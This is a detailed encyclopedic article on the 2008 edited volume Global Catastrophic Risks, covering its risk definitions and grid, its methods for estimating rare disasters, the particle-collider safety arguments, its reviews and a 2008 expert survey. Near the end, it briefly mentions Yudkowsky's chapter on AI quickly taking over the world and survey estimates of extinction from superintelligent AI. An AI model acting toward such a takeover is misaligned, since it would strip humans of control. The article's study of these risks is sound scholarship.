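# Global Catastrophic Risks, the 2008 Book Edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković

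## What the book is and what it counts as a global catastrophic risk

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) is a collection of 22 chapters on disasters that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide, such as asteroid impacts, pandemics, nuclear war and lasting tyranny. Its editors are Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher with a background in physics and computational neuroscience, and Milan Ćirković, an astronomer at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade. Oxford University Press published the book on 3 July 2008. A paperback followed in 2011, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's listing, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015).

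The project began during Ćirković's stay in Oxford in 2004. A year later Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University that studied large questions about humanity's prospects until it closed in April 2024. Work on the book took place at the institute and at the Belgrade observatory. Anders Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, counts the book among the key achievements of the institute's early period, when it had only three salaried researchers besides the director.

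### Contents and authors

The book opens with the editors' introduction and eight background chapters on the far future of the universe, human evolution, apocalyptic belief, errors of judgement, the distortions that arise because only survivors can collect evidence, systems engineering, insurance, and public policy. Three chapters on risks from nature cover super-eruptions, comets and asteroids, and radiation from space. The next part, on unintended consequences, covers climate change, pandemics, artificial intelligence, particle accelerators and social collapse. The last part, on hostile acts, covers nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, nanotechnology and totalitarianism.

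The contributors had varied backgrounds. Frank Wilczek had won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2004, Richard Posner was a federal appeals judge in Chicago, and Edwin Kilbourne had spent his career on influenza viruses and vaccines. Peter Taylor had worked for 25 years in the City of London, much of that time in insurance. Others worked at small organisations devoted to a single technology, such as the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. There were 25 experts according to the Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) page and 26 according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* site. The higher count includes Martin Rees, the cosmologist and then president of the Royal Society, who wrote the foreword but no chapter.

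Bostrom and Ćirković concede that their division of risks by cause is a convenience and often arbitrary. Earthquakes are natural, but the harm they do depends on where and how people build. If everyone lived in tents, or far from fault lines and coasts, earthquakes would do little damage. People cause nuclear war, yet its fallout and the chance of a firestorm depend partly on wind and rain. Although most pathogens arise in nature, the book puts pandemics in the part on unintended consequences because travel, trade and settlement do so much to spread disease.

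The editors did not give each danger space in proportion to its importance. They admit that the book favours smaller risks that scientists have studied well, and they regret that it has no chapter on large-scale conventional war. Some chapters cover risks that turn out to be tiny, because the editors think this is useful to know and the method may be useful again.

### The definition and the grid

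Bostrom and Ćirković use "global catastrophic risk" loosely to mean a risk that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". They count a disaster that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, such as an influenza pandemic, even if some region escapes unharmed, but not one that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage, such as a major earthquake. They don't specify where the threshold lies between these because they see no need yet for a precise cut-off.

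Many past events count as global catastrophes by the upper mark. The editors' partial list includes the two world wars, the Spanish flu, the Black Death in Europe, the An Shi Rebellion of 756–763 and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. Several of these struck only one country or continent. In practice, then, the definition depends mostly on the number of dead, and "global" means something close to "very large".

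To sort risks by severity the editors use three variables. Scope is how many people (or other beings that matter morally) a disaster would affect. Intensity is how badly it would affect them. Probability is how likely the disaster is, on the best judgement that current evidence allows. Scope and intensity form a grid, and the editors place everyday misfortunes in it next to historic ones:

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Terminal |
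|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Warming of 0.001°C | Spanish flu pandemic | Ageing (with a question mark) |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

A further row at the top, for trans-generational scope, covers harm to people now alive and to all the generations that could come to exist. Global catastrophic risks are those of global or trans-generational scope and of endurable or terminal intensity, which makes four boxes. Probability, which would need a third axis, affects how much a risk should worry anyone but not which box it belongs in. Classifying an event by the grid and by its death toll can give different results: genocide is in the local row, outside the four boxes, but the Nazi genocides appear on the list of past global catastrophes.

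Existential risks are trans-generational in scope and terminal in intensity. They threaten to end Earth-originating intelligent life, or to reduce its quality of life permanently and drastically compared with what would otherwise have been possible. Bostrom and Ćirković single these risks out because humanity could not recover from an existential disaster or learn from it, so all precautions have to come beforehand. They add that how much worse such a disaster would be than one humanity survives depends on how much weight to give to people who do not yet exist, which is a contested question in ethics. They wanted more serious study of existential risk, but chose the wider subject of global catastrophic risk as a broader foundation.

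The wording of this definition has changed more than once. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), the paper that introduced the concept, described an outcome that would annihilate intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The 2008 book replaced potential with quality of life. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) returned to potential, now "for desirable future development". The choice can matter. If climate change permanently cut the number of people the Earth could support, and the few who remained lived well, humanity would have lost much of its potential, but the quality of each life might be no lower. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) uses a case of reduced carrying capacity to show why a definition based only on extinction is too narrow. She compares definitions based on extinction, lost value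 and lost potential, and finds that usage still varies.

### Three hard cases

Infectious disease killed about 15 million people a year when the book appeared, roughly a quarter of all deaths. Bostrom and Ćirković accept that one could call this an ongoing catastrophe instead of a risk. Counting each pathogen separately does not remove the difficulty, since HIV/AIDS alone killed nearly 3 million people a year, and heart disease and cancer raise the same problem. The difficulty arises because the editors' thresholds specify no time period, so any cause that kills a million people a year will reach 10 million deaths within a decade. They do not fix this, but they do say it would be perverse if research on possible catastrophes drew attention away from actual ones.

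Ageing is a harder case still. The editors estimate that it causes perhaps two-thirds of the 57 million deaths each year. They reach such a figure by comparing death rates across age groups and attributing the excess among older people to ageing, whatever cause the death certificate gives. They leave ageing off the list of risks only because it is certain, and write that it would go straight to the top if it were merely probable. Their three variables allow a probability of one, so the exclusion rests on the ordinary meaning of "risk". They in effect acknowledge this when they argue that partial progress against ageing might save more lives than completely eliminating some of the dangers that have whole chapters in the book.

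Bostrom and Ćirković also count some disasters that are probably impossible. Most physicists think that particle accelerators cannot destroy the Earth, so the objective risk, which depends on how the world really is, is probably zero. But they still count it as a subjective risk, which depends on what we know. Similarly, they say, someone who cannot tell whether a cave contains a lion has good reason to stay out, even if the cave is empty. Bostrom had earlier applied this reasoning to the first atomic bomb test. Some of those involved worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was impossible, but given what was known at the time, he counts the test as the first human-made existential risk.

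Risk in the book is subjective in the sense that it depends partly on what we don't know. There may be no large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in the next few centuries, but the risk remains until astronomers have mapped the orbits. A survey that finds nothing reduces the risk, even though the asteroids' orbits are the same as before. This definition seems right for anyone who has to make decisions, but it means that many of the probabilities will be imprecise. The editors openly accept this. They write that there is no rigorous way to assign a probability to a serious biological attack by terrorists in the next decade, and that studying only the risks that allow rigorous methods would be "misplaced scientism" and would leave out many of the largest risks.

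### The case for a single field

Bostrom and Ćirković raise the objection on their first page that, with a definition this wide, the book may be as ill-conceived as a volume on "Gardening, Matrix Algebra, and the History of Byzantium". Their reply rests on four premises.

Different disasters do harm in some of the same ways, so one remedy may help with several of them. A large asteroid impact, a super-eruption and a nuclear war would each throw soot and aerosols (fine airborne particles) into the atmosphere and cool the climate. Much of the damage from a pandemic or an act of nuclear terrorism would come from the social disorder that followed. The world's grain stocks amounted to about two months' supply, and the editors point out that a larger reserve would help after any disaster that temporarily cut harvests.

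People also make the same errors about all of these dangers, from asteroids to viruses. Psychologists have found, for example, that overconfidence distorts judgement and that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake.

Because attention is limited and protection is expensive, a society needs to compare the risks it faces. If it considers them one at a time, it may focus on the one or two that interest the public or experts most and neglect others that are worse or easier to reduce.

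Lastly, a precaution against one danger can increase another, and a specialist in the first may never notice. The editors give no example at this point, but Bryan Caplan's chapter on totalitarianism does. Stronger global institutions may be desirable for other reasons, but if a world government became tyrannical, there would be no foreign rival to bring it down.

The editors claim only that their subject is "at least somewhat more useful and coherent" than the imaginary volume, and they establish this. A government with a fixed budget has to weigh asteroid surveys against vaccines, whereas nobody has to choose between gardening and matrix algebra to save lives. But some of the four premises apply to only part of the book's list of dangers, and others apply well beyond it. Soot and aerosols connect only three of the many disasters listed. The argument from social breakdown does not cover accelerators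 or superintelligent machines, as the editors acknowledge, because the likely outcomes there are complete safety or complete ruin. Errors of judgement affect every danger in the book, but also many smaller ones. The case depends mostly on the need to compare risks, which applies just as well to heart disease or ageing, though these fall outside the book's definition. The four premises therefore make a good case for studying these dangers together, but a weaker one for thinking that they form a natural kind.

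### Later challenges to the scheme

Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, criticised the grid for mixing space and time on its scope axis. Personal, local and global scope describe how far a harm extends in space, while trans-generational scope also involves time. Putting all four on one axis implies that a harm to one person cannot pass down the generations, so the grid has no box for a survivable mutation that a parent hands on to children. Torres suspects that the trans-generational row was added because of ageing. Bostrom's 2002 grid had only six boxes, and any risk that was both "global" and "terminal" counted as existential. Ageing would have qualified because it kills everybody, even though humanity carries on.

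Torres also criticizes the intensity axis. The editors define "terminal" to include a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life, which people can survive, so the terminal and endurable categories overlap. "Imperceptible" is a mild form of endurable, and Torres compares setting the two side by side to calling a kitchen a "small house". Torres proposes separating scope in space from scope in time and keeping only two intensities, endurable and terminal.

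These points about the axes are sound, and the new scheme has a place for the inherited mutation. But it is too broad, because Torres counts every event of global scope as a global catastrophic risk and has removed the imperceptible column. A warming of 0.001°C would now qualify. The closest Bostrom has come to answering the criticism is a 2013 revision, published two years before it. He renamed the worst intensity "crushing", which removes the suggestion that everyone dies, and added a "pan-generational" level for harm to all or almost all future generations, but space and time still share an axis. The dispute affects little in the book, because the verbal definition of existential risk works without the diagram, and Torres keeps the general idea behind it.

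In 2018, Avin, Wintle and colleagues at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, including Rees, proposed a more useful change in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*. Instead of dividing risks into nature, accident and malice, they classified each scenario by which critical system it would break, how the failure would spread around the world, and which failures of prevention or mitigation would let it happen. A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form. An asteroid impact, for example, would break the food supply by spreading dust through the air and blocking sunlight, and the failure of prevention would be the lack of technology to deflect the asteroid.

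Sorted this way, asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear war fall together, although the book puts nuclear war two parts away from the others. The editors had noticed the link and used it to defend their subject. Avin and colleagues organise the subject around it and use it to ask whether ways of producing food without sunlight deserve more money than they would seem to if each disaster were considered alone. They also cover a narrower range of risks than the book does, considering scenarios that could threaten the majority of the human population, a far higher threshold than 10 million deaths.

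The scheme is unfinished. Its table sorts eight scenarios by critical system and means of spread, but omits failures of prevention because these divide each scenario into many finer ones. The paper acknowledges that the critical systems overlap, and that even an exhaustive search of the combinations would not guarantee against surprises. Which measure is best to fund depends on its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each disaster, as well as on how many disasters it helps against.

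## How to estimate disasters that are rare or have never happened

No accelerator disaster has ever happened, and the most recent super-eruptions happened long before writing existed, so these risks can't be estimated by counting recent cases, as motor insurers do with crashes. Estimates rest instead on expert judgement, traces in rock and ice, and models. Several of the book's background chapters explain how each of these can mislead.

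### Errors of judgement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on artificial intelligence, reviews the psychology in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). One example is scope neglect, in which people's concern does not grow with the size of a harm. In 1993 William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

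The studies that Yudkowsky cites on human lives gave less consistent results. In one, the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water rose 600-fold and the amount people would pay to avoid it rose fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. In another, a tenfold change in the number of lives saved made no difference. Later surveys have often found that people will pay more to protect more, though usually far less than in proportion. This finding is better supported than the flat result for the birds, and it is enough to support Yudkowsky's point that a risk of 100 million deaths does not seem ten times as urgent as a risk of 10 million.

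The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice, to 88 undergraduates, and 89% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave significantly higher estimates for a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break.

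Some critics suspected that the students had misread the question, so Tversky and Kahneman offered 125 students $25 if the sequence they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. Most (65%) bet on green-red-green-red-red-red over the same sequence without its first green, although the longer one cannot appear unless the shorter one does. The Linda result is easy to reproduce, but the size of the effect depends on the wording. Far fewer people go wrong when asked how many of 100 such women would fit each description, though that wording is little help to someone judging a single future event.

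The conjunction fallacy makes a detailed story of disaster seem more likely than a vague one. It can also make a technology seem safer than it is. If the technology is safe only when five separate safeguards all hold, each added safeguard makes the account of its safety more convincing but less likely to be true. Yudkowsky warns that people easily turn research on biases against their opponents. He advises them to find the factual errors in an argument before looking for biases in the person who made it.

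### What survivors can see

Even an unbiased person may be misled by the evidence about past disasters. In *Observation selection effects and global catastrophic risks* (2008), Ćirković starts from the fact that only survivors can examine the past. Suppose that, over some long period, a disaster has a 10% chance of striking a planet like ours, and a 90% chance of leaving no observers if it does. Out of 1,000 such planets, 900 escape the disaster and 100 are struck, of which ten still have observers. That leaves 910 planets with observers, and ten of those, or 1.1%, have the disaster in their past. Anyone who took that frequency for the real risk would underestimate it by a factor of about nine.

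If P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance that it leaves no observers, survivors find it in their past with probability P(1−Q)/(1−PQ). Ćirković prints PQ/(1−P+PQ), which is equivalent only if Q is the chance of survival. His text defines Q as the chance of extinction, but this is a mistake, since he later sets Q to zero for disasters that nobody could survive. If P is 0.1, a reader who followed his definition and set Q to 0.9 would get about 9% and see almost no bias.

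The deadlier a type of disaster is, the weaker its absence from the record is as evidence that it is unlikely. If it always kills everybody, its absence is no evidence at all. This undermines the common argument that humanity need not worry about extinction because it has not happened yet. Ćirković limits the correction to natural hazards that strike at random and leave traces. He points out that the Moon offers a partial check on estimates of asteroid impacts, because its craters erode far more slowly than the Earth's. His 2010 paper with Sandberg and Bostrom, *Anthropic shadow*, developed the idea and gave the effect its usual name.

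Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that there are histories we could never discover, but denies that they bias estimates based on the historical record. One reason to agree with him is that our survival is evidence. Suppose the chance of the disaster is either 50% or 1%, and it again leaves no observers nine times out of ten. If we take our survival for granted, a clean record is 91% likely in the first case and 99.9% likely in the second, so it barely helps us tell which is true. But someone who did not assume our survival would expect to find us alive with a clean record 50% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second. That finding would nearly double the odds in favour of the lower risk, with no correction needed. It is disputed whether we may reason this way about our own survival, and Ćirković's chapter treats the question as more settled than it is.

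### Eruptions, impacts and exploding stars

*Super-volcanism and other geophysical processes* (2008), by the geologist Michael Rampino, covers super-eruptions, the most frequent of the large natural hazards. It uses a 1990 estimate that eruptions of the largest class occur about once every 50,000 years. The danger comes mainly from sulphur, which forms a haze of acid droplets high in the atmosphere that blocks sunlight for years. A single night of frost in the growing season could destroy Asia's rice crop, and a temperature drop of 3–4°C would end grain production in Canada.

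Rampino's main case is Toba, a volcano in Sumatra that erupted about 75,000 years ago. The editors write in their introduction that land temperatures fell by 5–15°C worldwide, but in Rampino's chapter that range comes from simulations of nuclear winter for latitudes between 30 and 70 degrees north. Scaling up from the 1815 eruption of Tambora, he estimates that the northern hemisphere cooled by about 3.5°C on average.

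Genetic studies suggested that the human population had once shrunk to perhaps 500 breeding women, or 4,000 people in all, and Stanley Ambrose proposed in 1998 that the Toba eruption was the cause. Rampino's chapter gives reasons to doubt this. The population apparently stayed small for some 20,000 years, while Toba's sulphur spans about six years of Greenland's ice. The genetic dates are also too imprecise to connect the two events, and Rampino cites a 2003 paper that rejects the link.

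Later evidence has further weakened the theory that the Toba super-eruption, the book's best example of one nearly ending humanity, did so. In 2013 researchers reported that mud from the bed of Lake Malawi contained ash from Toba but no sign of severe cooling in East Africa. In 2018 archaeologists reported that people at Pinnacle Point, on the South African coast, had lived through the eruption and thrived. However, super-eruptions now look more frequent than the book supposed. Also in 2018, a team led from the University of Bristol allowed for eruptions missing from the older record and estimated the average interval at about 17,000 years, with a range of 5,200 to 48,000.

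Asteroids are easier to study because astronomers can find them before they arrive. William Napier's chapter, *Hazards from comets and asteroids* (2008), draws on craters, telescope surveys and calculations of how orbits change. In the editors' summary, an object one or two kilometres across could disrupt civilisation, and one ten kilometres across would have a good chance of causing human extinction. Napier estimates that the risk to an average person is about the same as the risk from air travel.

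Bostrom and Ćirković report that the Spaceguard survey aimed to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide by the end of 2008. NASA announced in 2011 that astronomers had passed that mark, and none of the known objects is on course to hit the Earth in the coming century. In the first test of deflection, in 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft struck a small asteroid, Dimorphos, and shortened its orbit around a larger companion by about half an hour. The risk from large asteroids has therefore shrunk since 2008, although comets remain harder to find in advance.

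The physicist Arnon Dar considers the risks from exploding stars, solar flares and cosmic rays. The editors report his findings that these risks appear very small and require no response beyond basic research.

Many later writers have dismissed natural risks as a group because humanity has survived them for so long. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) gives one standard formula for the yearly probability of an event that has not happened in n years, 1/(3n). For 200,000 years of human history, the result is about 2 in a million. For the 77 years since the first nuclear weapon, it is about 4 in 1,000, but only because the record is short, since the formula uses no information about nuclear weapons.

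Baum objects that the hazards may have stayed the same while the people exposed to them changed. For most of the 200,000 years, humans had no power grids, no world trade in food and no cities of millions. Their survival shows that scattered foragers could live through natural hazards, but it shows little about whether a global civilisation could, and civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old. The long record therefore constrains estimates of extinction risk much more tightly than estimates of collapse risk. The argument does not establish that modern societies are more fragile, because they also have grain stores, forecasts and vaccines.

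### Averages, tails and models

Risk analysts commonly multiply each possible harm by its probability and add up the results. In *Systems-based risk analysis* (2008), the systems engineer Yacov Haimes objects to relying on this expected value alone. In his example of groundwater polluted with a solvent, a 10% chance of two parts per billion adds 0.2 to the expected concentration, and so does a 1 in 100,000 chance of 20,000 parts per billion. No official would regard the two as equivalent.

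Haimes proposes dividing the outcomes into bands, from common and mild to rare and severe, and calculating a separate average for each. The decision-maker then sees the average harm in the worst band next to the overall average and the cost of prevention. In principle, an overall average could also give extreme outcomes more weight if it measured harm instead of concentration, provided that 20,000 parts per billion does more than 10,000 times the harm of two. The bands would still show officials how severe the rare outcomes are, which a single average does not. Officials must still decide how much to spend, and the analyst has to choose where to divide the bands and estimate a probability for the worst one, where data are scarcest.

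In *Catastrophes and insurance* (2008), insurance specialist Peter Taylor explains why estimated probabilities of rare disasters are often too precise. He separates three sources of uncertainty. The first is chance, as in a game of dice, where the odds are known but the next throw is not. The second is the model's parameters, such as how much damage a given wind speed does to a given type of house. The third is the model itself, which may leave out something important. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, rebuilding costs rose far more than insurers had allowed for.

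Underwriters have a crude defence against the last two. Their saying "nothing is less than one on line" means that they never price a remote layer of risk as if a total loss were less likely than once in a century, whatever their computer models calculate. Taylor suggests the more systematic approach of running several models, weighting each one and combining their results. This works for hurricanes, because past storms help to show which models to trust. He concedes that for new technologies there is little or no evidence for choosing between models, and he asks whether the main danger may be something that none of them includes.

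### The particle collider

Frank Wilczek's chapter concerns the fear that a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth, a danger that has no useful record of past losses and, if real, would leave no survivors. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, describes three ways this might happen. If empty space is not in its lowest energy state, a collision might start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would spread at the speed of light, a possibility Wilczek helped analyse in 1982. A collision might also make a strangelet, a clump of quarks that converts ordinary matter into more of itself, or a black hole that grows until it consumes the planet.

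The main argument that particle accelerators are safe is that cosmic rays strike the Moon and other bodies at energies far above anything an accelerator can reach, and the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years. Physicists have had to repair this argument twice. One problem was that debris from a cosmic ray collision flies off at great speed, while debris from two beams colliding head-on may stay and do damage. In 1999 Dar and colleagues addressed this by considering collisions between cosmic rays in open space. They estimated the chance of a strangelet disaster at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State at less than 2 in a billion per year.

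The second repair dealt with Ćirković's problem, that nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out this problem in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, and used the age of the Earth to solve it. Earth-like planets elsewhere in the galaxy are on average nearly two billion years older, so if disasters often sterilised whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. From this they calculated that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year.

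Ord and colleagues object to taking any such figure at face value. A calculation gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. The full probability needs a second term:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the reported risk of a disaster is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument behind that figure is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly matter.

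A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 papers per 1,000 if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. They divide possible flaws into theory, model and calculation, a finer scheme than Taylor's because it includes plain mistakes. Lord Kelvin greatly underestimated the Earth's age because his theory of its heat left out radioactivity, which was then unknown. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 left one reaction out of their model and got 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The 1999 paper by Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. The book's chapters on method also contain errors. Besides Ćirković's slip over Q, Haimes puts 0.032% of a normal distribution more than four standard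 deviations above the average, when the correct figure is about 0.003%.

The weak part of the reasoning is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is. It could be very low, because a mistake in a proof of safety does not create a danger, and a strangelet disaster would still need several unproven hypotheses to be true. Ord and colleagues reply that anyone who wants a very low number should give reasons for it. For the Large Hadron Collider, they suppose a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, so the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. That seems easy to believe, but it is a judgement rather than a result from physics.

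Adding independent arguments improves a risk estimate more than deriving a smaller probability from one argument. A 2008 study by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against danger from black holes. First, the black holes should evaporate. Second, if they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. Third, if both arguments failed, any black holes that could destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because all three arguments would have to fail. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure applies only if the physics is right, and no one can be that sure of an argument.

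### What precautions are worth

In *Public policy towards catastrophe* (2008), the judge Richard Posner expresses the risk of catastrophe in dollars. Economists infer the value of a life from what people pay to avoid small risks. Someone who would pay $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death values their life at $7 million, which was about the median estimate for an American worker. Posner values the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion, or less than $100,000 for each person then alive, and calls this figure extremely conservative.

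He applies this to the collider in New York State. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million, the expected cost of extinction is $60 million a year. The machine cost $600 million to build and $130 million a year to run, and Posner guesses that its research was worth $250 million a year. Over ten years, costs and benefits both come to $2.5 billion. Because the building costs come first, any discounting of later years tips the balance against the machine, as he concludes. But other estimates of the risk give very different results:

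| Yearly risk | Source of the estimate | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 trillion | Tegmark and Bostrom's upper limit | $600 |
| 1 in 500 million | Dar and colleagues' upper limit | $1.2 million |
| 1 in 10 million | Posner's "best guess" | $60 million |
| 1 in 5 million | An upper limit from the laboratory's own review | $120 million |

The collider easily passes the test at the two lowest probabilities and clearly fails at the highest. The calculation therefore cannot settle whether it passes. The result depends more on the choice of probability than on any other input, except perhaps the value of the research.

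When nobody can estimate a disaster's probability, Posner works out what probability a government's spending implies. In Bostrom and Ćirković's example, a society that spends $1 million a year against a disaster that would do $1 billion of harm is acting as if the yearly risk were about 1 in 1,000. If this implied probability looks too low, the society may be spending too little.

NASA was then spending about $4 million a year on its asteroid search. Rampino quotes an estimate that an impact large enough to kill 1.5 billion people happens about once in 100,000 years. At $100,000 a life, far below Posner's figure for Americans, the deaths alone would cost $150 trillion. Dividing the annual spending by that loss gives an implied probability of about 1 in 38 million a year, nearly 400 times lower than the estimate Rampino quotes.

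That does not mean that NASA should have spent 400 times as much. Bostrom and Ćirković point out in a footnote that if $1 million pays for every possible precaution, there is no reason to spend more, however likely the disaster. Posner likewise argues that spending should depend on how much the next dollar would reduce the risk. The asteroid search is a good example, because there are only so many large asteroids to find. With more money in 2008, astronomers could have found them sooner. Once they have found nearly all of them, further spending on the search does little to reduce the risk, even though an impact would be as harmful as before and the ratio would therefore show just as large a gap.

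## How the book was reviewed and its part in founding existential risk studies

*Risk Analysis* published a detailed scholarly review of the book early in 2009. In *Review of Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković (eds.), Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2009) welcomed the book's breadth. Earlier books on the subject each had a single author, and he thought a topic touching so many disciplines needed a team. In his view, people can ask which danger is most pressing only if they study the dangers together. A joint volume also exposes disagreements, such as whether physicists should go ahead with collider experiments that some people consider dangerous. He saw a new field of study emerging.

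Baum also found that several chapters had missing references and that some chapters were clearly more authoritative than others. He considered biodiversity loss the most glaring omission among the hazards, and formal ways of consulting experts the most glaring among the methods. One such way is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and then revise their own.

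Both gaps had already come up less than three weeks after publication, when academics and policymakers met in Oxford to discuss how governments should prepare for catastrophes. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008) reports that participants discussed at length the mass extinction of species, a risk that no speaker had raised. Someone replied that the book had a chapter about past extinctions, but that is a different subject. The workshop also advised governments to use the Delphi method and prediction markets when assessing such risks.

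On the book's website, Bostrom and Ćirković quote one line from a review in *Nature*, which called the book "a mine of peer-reviewed information" on major risks. A longer excerpt on a bookseller's page adds that the book "works well". Both excerpts were chosen to promote the book, so they reveal little about the rest of the review.

The most hostile reviewer was Craig Lerner, a law professor at George Mason University. His review, *Risky Business*, appeared in The American Spectator by May 2009. He called the essays learned and generally balanced, but compared them with earlier failed predictions of disaster, such as Paul Ehrlich's 1968 claim that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. He complained that many of the chapters kept to the author's own specialty, and that experts tend to overstate the importance of what they know. He also warned that people who sound alarms about catastrophes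 often end up wanting to transfer power to global bodies.

Lerner took that last warning partly from the book itself, in Caplan's chapter on totalitarianism. Mike Treder, who co-wrote the chapter on nanotechnology, objected in *American Spectator reviews Catastrophic Risks* (Treder 2009) that Lerner's libertarian politics and his doubts about global warming had taken space from the book's other subjects. Lerner also misjudged Posner's expected cost for a collider disaster, which he supposed was probably higher than that of an Iranian atomic bomb. Posner's figure comes to only $60 million a year.

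His complaint about specialists is fairer, because one reason Bostrom and Ćirković give for studying these risks together is the need for "comparative judgments". Some of the background chapters apply one method to several dangers, as Posner does with asteroids and the collider, but the thirteen chapters on particular hazards mostly keep to their own subjects. The book never ranks all thirteen hazards on one scale or works out which precautions would save the most lives for the money.

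Readers had to make the comparisons themselves. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Book review* combines two chapters to conclude that super-eruptions are likelier than asteroids to kill a large share of humanity, but less likely to kill everyone, because volcanoes have a lower maximum size. Yudkowsky also wrote the chapter on artificial intelligence, which the reviewer thought was probably the most important, since few people trying to build an AI seemed to understand the possibilities it describes. Its claims about how fast an AI could take over the world seemed implausible to the reviewer, but its warning required only that whoever came first have a large advantage.

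Caplan wrote on the blog Econlib (2008) that the book had failed to scare him, although he had contributed to it. Only nuclear war concerned him, and he doubted that any of the other dangers threatened his readers more than air travel. He still thought the research worth doing. He reasoned that if a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk to seven billion people has an expected cost of $70 billion, so a chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of removing that risk is worth $70,000. His calculation counts only people now alive, and the figure for a risk of extinction would be much larger if it also gave weight to future generations.

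### The Oxford conference and its survey

The Future of Humanity Institute launched the book at a conference in Oxford on 17–20 July 2008. The sessions followed the book's division of risks, and the book's authors gave 14 of the 21 talks. One of the other talks presented the paper by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg on the chance that a safety argument is flawed. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Conference* page, the event aimed to bring together scholars from many disciplines to discuss shared problems and methods.

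The meeting also produced something the book lacked, a set of estimates on one scale. The organisers asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Some questions concerned molecular nanotechnology, meaning hypothetical machines that would build objects to atomic precision by placing molecules one by one. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, give these medians, though not the number of people who answered:

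| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made by molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
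| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%. Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, but some people may have left a blank to mean zero, which would make the medians too high. They also expected several biases, such as people's tendency to give higher probabilities when a question splits an event into its possible causes, and to overrate dangers that come easily to mind. People who choose to attend a conference on global catastrophe also probably worry about it more than other experts do.

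The extinction medians for the eight causes add up to about 17.6%, of which nanotechnology and AI contribute 10.5 points. The sum is only rough, because medians do not strictly add and the figure for all wars includes nuclear war. Still, more than half of the expected danger came from technologies that nobody had yet built. Unusually, the median for AI was 5% both for a billion deaths and for extinction, as if a disaster on that scale would leave no survivors. For natural pandemics, the median for extinction was a hundredth of the median for a billion deaths.

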